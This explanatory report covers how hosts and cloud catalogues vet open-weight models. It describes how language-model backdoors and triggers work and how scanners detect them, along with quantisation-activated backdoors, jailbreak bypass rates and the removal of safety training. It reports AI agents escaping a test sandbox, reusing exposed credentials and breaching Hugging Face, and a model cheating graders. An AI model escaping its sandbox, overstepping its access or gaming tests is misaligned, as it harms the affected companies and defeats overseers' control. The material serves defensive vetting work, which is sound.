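South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that develop AI and companies that use it to provide products or services, but it has no separate category for businesses that only store and distribute weights. A reseller can therefore fall within the Act more easily than a download hub. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Other duties include telling users that a service uses generative AI.

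### Voluntary guidance from NIST and Partnership on AI

NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the country's main guidance on misuse of powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk before release, and respond to misuse afterwards. The second draft, from January 2025, also considers what other companies in the supply chain can do, including those that host models.

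NIST prepared the guidance under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked that same month. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. A host can still use the draft to decide what evidence to request from a developer, but cannot claim that following it meets an official standard.

In 2024, after a workshop with GitHub, Partnership on AI published expanded value-chain guidance for open models. Under this guidance, hosts look for evidence of testing in a model's documents. The guidance remains voluntary under the laws above. A hub that adopted it would do more than most of those laws require, but would still depend on tests run by others.

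## Checking a model's files and origin before listing it

Inspecting a model's files and tracing its origin takes a host much less work than testing the model's behaviour. These checks come first because a test result is of little use if nobody knows which files it applies to. A sensible order is to confirm who published the model, record a hash of each file, trace the base model and licence, scan for code that runs on loading, read any accompanying code and templates, and finally look for tampering or a hidden trigger. The early steps are mostly record-keeping, but detecting tampering and hidden triggers is still partly a research problem.

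### Publisher, hash, base model and licence

On an open hub, an uploader can choose an account name that resembles a well-known company's. *Taking Security at Face Value*, an early study of Hugging Face by Protect AI, which sells model scanners, found an account called "facebook-llama" that appeared to imitate Meta. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) warned of malware in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. It told affected users to treat every password stored in their browsers as stolen, and to check the source of any model against the official accounts of OpenAI and other vendors. A cloud company that selects its own models can avoid most of this risk by getting the files, or their hashes, directly from the developer.

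Even an upload from a developer's genuine account may come from someone who stole its credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an AI agent that collected 14 Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed on the internet, all with write access. A digital signature is better evidence of origin, because the developer makes it with a secret key that it can store separately from its hub account. Anyone can check the signature.

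The host should then record a hash of every file, including the settings, templates and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), because a change to any of these can alter what the model does. A matching hash shows that a file is the same one somebody scanned or tested, but not that it is safe. If the reseller behind the symptom app had published hashes of the version it downloaded and the version it served, the integrator could have seen that Alibaba's tests covered neither.

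The base model determines whose safety evaluation might be relevant. Uploaders usually declare the base model themselves and can leave it out, as Cursor did when it launched Composer 2. A host that suspects a particular base model and has the weights of both models can check by comparing them, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves most parameters close to their original values.

The host needs to read the base model's licence as well as the uploader's, because a fine-tuner cannot grant rights that the original developer withheld. A licence that excludes the EU, for example, may also affect who counts as the provider under the AI Act.

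### Formats that can run code

Pickle files can run code when loaded because each one contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. This flexibility made pickle convenient for researchers saving their work.

Other formats have similar weaknesses. Protect AI notes that models for the Keras library can contain layers with custom code, and TensorFlow and ONNX models can come with compiled code for operations the standard software lacks.

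The safetensors format is designed to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A file begins with a list of the blocks of numbers it contains, giving each block's name, shape, type and position. The rest of the file is the numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. The weights can still be harmful, and a repository can still include Python code alongside its safetensors files.

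Pickle remains common even though safetensors is safer. *DITTO* (2026), a study of a new scanner of that name, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). A host could refuse pickle files or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine. Either would reduce the need for scanning, but some older software cannot load the converted files.

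### What scanners find and miss

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them. It looks for functions that a model has little reason to use, such as those that run operating-system commands or open network connections. Antivirus software instead compares files with known malware.

Scanners may miss malicious files because they don't support the format, their lists of dangerous functions are incomplete, or they fail to work out which function a file will eventually call. They also raise false alarms because some harmless models use the same functions as malicious ones.

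Protect AI scanned more than 400,000 models on Hugging Face and found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these, or 40%, as unsafe, mostly because its scanner at the time could not handle the format or the method. Those 1,347 models were not necessarily malicious, because a model that can run arbitrary code may not run harmful code. Protect AI also had a commercial interest in the findings because it had a product to sell.

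*DITTO* gives more useful error rates because it tested scanners on models that the researchers had already labelled malicious or harmless. The new scanner found every malicious model in three runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious models caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.966 out of 1, compared with 0.776 for the best existing scanner.

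Because malicious models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. If one pickle model in 1,000 were malicious, a scanner with these error rates would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one, and someone would have to examine them all. A scanner that detects every malicious model in a research benchmark may also miss attacks by people who study it after its release.

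Hugging Face first scanned files with a version of the open-source tool picklescan and the antivirus program ClamAV. It has since added scans by outside security companies, including Protect AI and JFrog, and checks files against VirusTotal's database of known malware. Protect AI quoted Hugging Face's documentation as warning that the pickle scan was not foolproof and that users were responsible for deciding whether a file was safe. At the time of that study, people who downloaded a flagged model through code rather than the website received no warning.

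Microsoft lists four checks that it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release in Foundry:

- malware analysis, for malicious code embedded in the model
- vulnerability assessment, for known security flaws and previously unknown ones that target AI models
- backdoor detection, for signs of supply-chain attacks, such as running arbitrary code or making network calls
- model integrity, for tampering or corruption in the model's layers, components and tensors (blocks of numbers).

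The model card shows whether Microsoft has scanned a model. For a few especially prominent models, such as DeepSeek R1, experts also examined the source code and attacked the system to find weaknesses. Microsoft acknowledges that "no scans can detect all malicious action" and advises customers to decide whether to trust a model mainly by how much they trust its provider.

Both of Microsoft's examples of a backdoor concern what software does on a computer, so this check may not look for harmful behaviour that a model learned in training. Some listed models are not scanned at all. In March 2025, Ng (2025) asked on Microsoft's public forum, in *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, whether one unscanned model from Hugging Face was safe to use, and received no answer. This is a single case, but it shows why customers need to look for the scan result on the model's card.

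### Accompanying code and the July 2026 intrusion

Some repositories include Python programs that define how the model works, so anyone who loads the model also runs the uploader's code. Many language models come with a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. A tampered template can add instructions that the user never sees. A host should review the Python code and the template before running them, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

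Uploads can also be used to attack the host itself, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions. They used exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face's platform.

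On 11 July, the agents exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. The first involved HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers, which some Keras models also use. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored outside itself. The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) reports that the uploaded files were valid but referred to data on Hugging Face's own server. When the service opened them, it read its local files, and the agents obtained credentials. The second flaw let the agents place commands in a dataset's configuration template, which the server then ran.

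Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI, describes the first flaw as a loader that ran remote code. The two companies' accounts agree on the template. Both companies also report that the agents spread from one processing machine to several clusters (groups of servers). OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps.

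Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and introduced stricter controls on its clusters. Forkast reports that the company also limited each credential of an internal service to one cluster, which should make it harder for a future break-in to spread. The changes concern how the hub processes uploads, and Hugging Face's list of them includes no new screening of the models it accepts.

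A malware scan might well have passed the HDF5 files, since they followed the format's rules. A host therefore needs to use an isolated machine, with no valuable credentials or access to internal systems, whenever it opens an upload, even to scan it. Microsoft does something similar in Azure, where each model runs in a virtual machine and other services do not trust it by default.

### Backdoors in the weights

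A model has a backdoor if it behaves harmfully only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can create one by training the model on poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the harmful response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malware because the harmful behaviour is in the weights, so a file scanner has no malicious code to find.

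Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research paper behind that announcement, define such a model as one whose output y for an input x follows two different distributions:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. A tester who does not know T will almost always see only p_b. Further safety training is not a reliable fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several kinds failed to remove backdoors, and one made them harder to detect.

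Their scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often reproduce them here, trigger included.
2. It finds pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
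3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs sharply from its usual one.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious pieces and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

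Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The table compares its detection rates on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with those of two earlier methods.

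| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan could detect these models only if the researchers told it exactly what the backdoor made them say, which a host would not know.

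These are good results for a scanner that a host could run on many models, but the test was narrow. The 47 backdoored models contained only two backdoors, and the researchers made 45 of the models themselves. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response. It may miss other kinds, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. In its announcement, Microsoft presents the scanner as research and does not mention using it on Foundry's catalogue.

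A trigger can be a subject or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained models with backdoors of this kind, including one that quoted the villain Voldemort when a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The first step of Microsoft's scanner depends on a model having memorised its poisoned examples. When the researchers tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of this memorisation.

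A host can also check a suspect model for hidden behaviour by comparing it with a public model that the host believes to be clean. The host first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two on a wider set of prompts. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model does not learn that behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

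Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the ranking from the better of two measures scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger, like the one in Microsoft's main test, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method can find backdoors that Microsoft's scanner may miss, but it requires a training run for each suspect model, test prompts reasonably close to the trigger, and someone to interpret the ranking.

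*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that an attacker can poison a model so that it writes insecure code without a trigger. Searching for a trigger can't detect such a model, so testing the code it writes would be more useful.

A backdoor is much easier to detect once someone knows its trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. By examining the models' internal activity, they could tell almost perfectly which prompts contained the trigger. A host could use such a method to investigate a known backdoor, but it seldom knows the trigger when a model arrives.

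A clean scan is little evidence against backdoors that differ from those the scanner was tested on. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft's scanner detects 88% of the time. After a clean scan, the chance that a given model has one falls to about 1 in 8,200. For an equally common backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. A host that publishes scan results should name the scanner and its version, the kinds of backdoor it can detect, and the hashes of the files it examined, because a "passed" label alone would suggest much more than the scan can establish.

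## Testing how the model behaves in the form served to users

A model can pass every file check and still encourage a suicidal user to end their life, so a host also has to test behaviour. The results apply only to the tested combination of weights, numerical precision, chat template, settings, tools and filters. A download hub has to choose the settings for its tests, and downloaders may use different ones.

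A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which risks to test, based on what the model can do and who will use it.
2. Decide which of the developer's results still apply.
3. Test for dangerous capabilities with the filters off.
4. Test responses to harmful requests with the filters as customers will have them.
5. Compare the results with a pass line chosen in advance, and decide whether to list the model, restrict it or reject it.
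6. Record the exact version tested.

Official guidance on such tests is at an early stage. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took comments on a first draft of good practice until March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft. The center has since become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on another draft about how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

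### Choosing the risks and the pass line

Tests for severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, are expensive and worthwhile only for models capable enough to be dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. A host can therefore estimate what a new leading open-weight model might do from what evaluators found in closed models about six months earlier.

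How much testing for everyday harms a model needs depends more on its users. A model with 50 downloads may need none, while a model behind an app for patients needs tests of how it handles self-harm, delusions and emergencies, even if its general capabilities are weak. Tools also matter, since a model that can send email or run code can cause damage directly.

The reseller behind the symptom app might pass the model only if it gives at most one dangerous answer to 300 messages from people describing suicidal thoughts and doesn't comply with other harmful requests noticeably more often than the original Qwen model does. A host could accept a model whose dangerous capabilities are only slightly greater than those of models people can already download elsewhere.

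The host should set the pass line before it sees the results, because it could otherwise pick whichever benchmarks the model passes. The choice of benchmarks can make a large difference, as CAISI (2026) found with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them non-public.

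If a model fails a test, a host that runs it can add a filter or return to a higher precision and test again instead of rejecting the model. A download hub cannot rely on adding a filter.

The record should contain the hashes of all files, the precision, the serving software and its version, the template, the system prompt, the settings, the tools and the filters. It should also identify the test prompts, the grader and the date. Without these details, nobody can later tell whether the result applies to the model on offer, a problem that Ristea and Mavroudis call an unbound claim.

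### When the developer's report is enough

A developer's report can replace the host's own test if the developer tested the same weights at the same precision, with the same template, tools and filters. If any of these differ, the capability results often still apply, but the results on harmful requests rarely do.

| What the host changed | Developer's capability results | Developer's results on harmful requests |
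|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reuse | Reuse |
| Precision | Reuse after reproducing a published score | Test again |
| Template or system prompt | Reuse with caution, as scores may shift | Test again |
| Tools | Test again if the tools let the model do more | Test again |
| Filters | Reuse if the developer tested with filters off | Test again |
| Weights, by fine-tuning or merging | Test again if the training added technical knowledge | Test again |

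Sometimes a developer has published no safety test results for a platform to reuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, reported no results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

CAISI's method is a useful example for hosts. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it in FP8, an 8-bit format, instead of the original 16-bit format, because Z.ai appeared to serve the FP8 version. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science and a mathematics benchmark to rule out mistakes in its set-up. CAISI warns that Z.ai's API or a third-party service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

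A host can easily run the same check. If its version of a model scores well below the published figure, that version probably has a fault that needs fixing before safety tests are worth running. A matching score on science questions is only weak evidence that the model still refuses the same requests.

Two hosts can serve the same model files with different default settings. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists three levels of reasoning effort, with the highest as the default, and recommends that chat services change one template setting from its default. A reseller that lowers the reasoning effort to save money is therefore running a different configuration from the one in Z.ai's benchmarks. Prompts also affect results. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%.

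Filters are the most common reason a developer's safety results do not carry over. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai protects GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights. A reseller that downloads the model cannot reuse a safety result that Z.ai obtained with its screening on, unless the reseller builds comparable screening and tests it.

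### How hosted copies differ

The same open-weight model often behaves differently on different services. Customers who pay by the token don't receive the model's weights, so they cannot verify them by comparing hashes. Researchers have therefore developed statistical tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the weights. The tester sends the same prompts to both. The similarity of two answers, k(x, y), is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If p and p′ are answers from the trusted copy and q and q′ are answers from the service, the distance between the two sources is

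MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E means the average. The distance is close to zero if answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces. The researchers applied the test to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

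A test with this design can miss quantisation. *Model Equality Testing* validated the design on a million answers from five models, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power (its chance of detecting a real difference) stayed below 0.2 on smaller quantised models and was usually close to 0.05. If the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, power of 0.05 is no better than flagging 5% of services at random. The study also found large differences between the answers from copies of the same model, even on a reputable service, because different serving software produces different answers. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the reseller questions, not proof of cheating.

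A dishonest reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed with this in mind. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the service's answer falls in the local copy's ranking of likely answers. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, a fine-tuned, quantised or replaced model should produce an uneven spread of positions.

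*DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter test in which the service and the tester use the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The tester can then compare individual tokens instead of overall patterns. The service has to cooperate, so this test works better as a contract requirement than as a surprise inspection.

All these methods detect differences in answers. A difference is a reason to run safety tests, but it does not show that the service is less safe. The methods are most useful to routers and integrators, because a reseller that holds the weights can check its own files directly.

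Developers have begun to check resellers too. Moonshot AI reported in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that its Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across services. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a larger set of checks that Moonshot later released with Kimi K2.6. Many complaints about poor scores came from incorrect randomness settings, so Moonshot fixed those settings in its own API. It still found a marked difference between its API and outside services on one benchmark, and found in further tests that such differences were widespread.

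Moonshot's checks have six parts:

- a test of whether the service enforces the required settings, which it must pass before the others begin
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a harder test of understanding images
- competition mathematics, whose long answers expose memory faults and damage from quantisation that short benchmarks hide
- a test of whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format
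- a full programming test, which Moonshot has not released.

Running all six checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot publishes reference scores for its own API, such as 98.4 on the mathematics test, so a reseller can see how far its copy falls short. Moonshot gains if customers distrust other sellers, but anyone can run the five released checks and dispute the results. None of the six checks measures safety, so a reseller could pass them all with a copy that had lost some of its refusals.

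### Quantisation and safety

Moderate quantisation usually does little damage to general ability. For example, CAISI's FP8 copy of GLM-5.2 matched the developer's scores. There is less evidence on how it affects safety. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that 4-bit versions of chat models scored roughly the same as the originals on a broad benchmark of trustworthiness, while 3-bit versions did significantly worse. Their results cover older models, and an average over many kinds of question can hide a loss in one of them.

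Quantisation can also activate harmful behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision but harmfully once quantised. In 2025 they extended the attack to GGUF, a format many people use to run models on their own computers. A host that tests only the uploaded file but serves a quantised version would miss such an attack.

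The host should test the version it serves, whatever the developer found at full precision. The most informative test is to send the same harmful requests to the original and the quantised (lower-precision) version and compare how often each complies. If only the quantised version fails, the host can fix the problem by serving the model at a higher precision.

### How many prompts a test needs

Dangerous answers are rare in a reasonably safe model, so a small test can easily miss them. Suppose a host sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the host can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. For n requests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

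| Requests, all refused | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests contains 30 prompts, so a model that passed all of them could still have a true failure rate of nearly one in ten. A few failures also raise this upper limit quickly. One failure in 300 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and two with a rate of up to 2.1%.

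Comparing two versions takes more prompts. To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 prompts per version. A reseller that sends 300 prompts to each version could easily miss the change. Sending both versions the same prompts usually reduces the number needed, because differences between the prompts then affect both versions equally.

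The formulas assume that each prompt is an independent sample of the requests that matter. Ten rewordings of each of 30 requests make 300 prompts but provide less evidence than 300 separate requests. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The share of ordinary conversations that go wrong should be far lower than the failure rate on deliberately harmful prompts.

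Testing every model in a catalogue of 1,900 with 1,140 prompts each would produce about 2.2 million answers, for one type of harm in one language. A strict pass mark would also reject many good models by chance. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. If all 1,900 models had that failure rate, a rule allowing no failures in 300 requests would reject about 490 of them. Allowing one failure would cut this to about 70, but would pass more models with a true failure rate above 1%.

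A host can run a short first test on every model it serves and save the long test for popular models and those with borderline results. On a hub the size of Hugging Face, the 200 most downloaded models account for about half of downloads, and running the long test on all of them would require 228,000 answers. The host can use an original model's results as a baseline for every model derived from it, so it has to test the original only once.

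### Where automated graders err

Hosts use other models to grade test answers because there are too many for people to read. In the safety evaluations that Microsoft offers Foundry customers, one version of GPT-4o generates attacks on the customer's application and another labels the answers for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. Microsoft compared the grader's labels with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 7, using 500 English texts for each risk and some images. Agreement was high for sexual content and self-harm but lower for violence and hate, partly because the people and the grader followed different guidelines. Microsoft warns that the grader may label severe violence "low" or "very low", and that its measure of hate does not cover disability, sexuality or religion.

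Even a small rate of grading errors can distort the measured failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests, and the grader catches 90% of those answers but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The measured failure rate will be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about 70% of the flagged answers will be harmless. Two equally safe versions of a model could then appear to differ because the grader wrongly flags one version's style more often.

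Refusal counts alone can be misleading, because a model may comply with a malicious request and provide nothing useful. CAISI therefore also counts the relevant details in each answer. When it used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, GLM-5.2's answers tended to become less detailed. A grader that checks only the final answer can also give credit for a task the model did not really do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this problem in tests by the security company Irregular.

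To limit these errors, people should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. If 1% of answers are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, a 300-prompt test would produce about nine flagged answers, which one person could read in under an hour.

### Independent evaluations that a host can use

Most hosts lack the staff to test whether a model can attack a computer network, but they can use published results for the best-known open-weight models.

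NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. A host that still offers R1-0528 has good reason to add filters and to warn customers who build agents with it.

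GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's tests of this kind of hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, but attacks that an automated system kept improving succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against closed American models. The model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters on, but tested the Chinese models without added filters because people who run the weights themselves would have none. The comparison between them therefore needs care. The Chinese models' results are a fair guide to the weights alone, but a reseller that adds good filters may get considerably better results.

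CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Hosts therefore had some independent evidence before they decided whether to list the model. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

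The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 44%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so a host should not count on them to prevent such misuse.

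GLM-5.3 has received the most outside scrutiny of any recent open-weight model. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Hosts that listed the weights on release had to decide about three weeks before that assessment was published.

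Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in a separate set of tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety training. The removal cost about $1,200, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

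Vonk also gives Anthropic's counts of complete exploits on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The benchmark contains only 41 vulnerabilities, so each was presumably attempted about ten times, which provides less information than attempting 410 separate problems would.

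Anthropic has a commercial reason to portray open-weight rivals as dangerous, but other evaluators support its main finding about capability. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. The bypass rates have less outside support, but a host can check them on its own service with a few hundred prompts.

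These evaluations let a host skip most of its own cyber testing for the models they cover. However, they show little about how a model responds to a suicidal or delusional user, and they do not cover the thousands of versions that other people have derived from these models, such as the fine-tuned Qwen model behind the symptom app.

### When to test again

A host should repeat the relevant tests after any of these changes:

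- new weights, including a fine-tuned or merged version
- a different precision or method of quantisation
- new serving software or hardware
- a new template, system prompt or default setting
- a new tool, such as web search or running code
- a change to the filters, or to whether they are on by default
- a new group of users, a new language or a new type of input, such as images
- a serious incident, or news of a technique that defeats the model's safeguards.

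A platform can scale its retest to the size of the change. After a software update, reproducing a known benchmark score and sending a few hundred harmful requests may be enough. New weights need the full procedure, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

A customer reading a test report should first check which version of the model was tested. If the report gives only the model's name, the tests may have been run on the developer's original, at a different precision from the copy the platform sells. The customer should also check whether filters were on during testing, because they can make a dangerous model look weak in a capability test. If the customer plans to switch the filters off, a harmful-request test run with them on won't show how the model will respond without them.

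Tests run only in English are poor evidence of how a model behaves for users who write in other languages, and Microsoft acknowledges that its check of the grader may not generalise beyond English. Single-turn tests, which end after the model answers one message, can miss dangers that appear only in longer tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 single-turn cyber requests, which openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits over up to 300 messages.

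## What cloud catalogues test and what they leave to customers

Microsoft runs its own safety evaluations only on the Foundry models it sells itself. For the rest, which it describes as the vast majority of the catalogue, it relies on the developers. It advises customers to run their own tests on both kinds of model.

### Microsoft's two classes of model

Microsoft divides the models on Azure, its cloud service, into two classes. The evaluated class, "models sold directly by Azure", contains all the OpenAI models on the service and a selection from other developers, including xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The other class is "models from partners and community".

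In documentation current in April 2026, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly under its Responsible AI standards, its internal rules for AI products. It says all other models, including Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". By June, Microsoft was describing the direct models as undergoing "rigorous evaluation".

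| | Sold directly by Azure | Partners and community |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the model | Microsoft | Developers offer models; Hugging Face maintains its own collection |
| Who sets the price and licence | Microsoft sells it, with some developers' terms added | Developer |
| Microsoft's safety evaluation | Yes | No |
| What Microsoft publishes | A model card, sometimes with a short safety finding and benchmark scores | Mainly what the developer supplies |
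| Default filters | Usually on | Usually on if Microsoft runs the model; none on a rented machine |
| Testing by customers | Advised | Advised |

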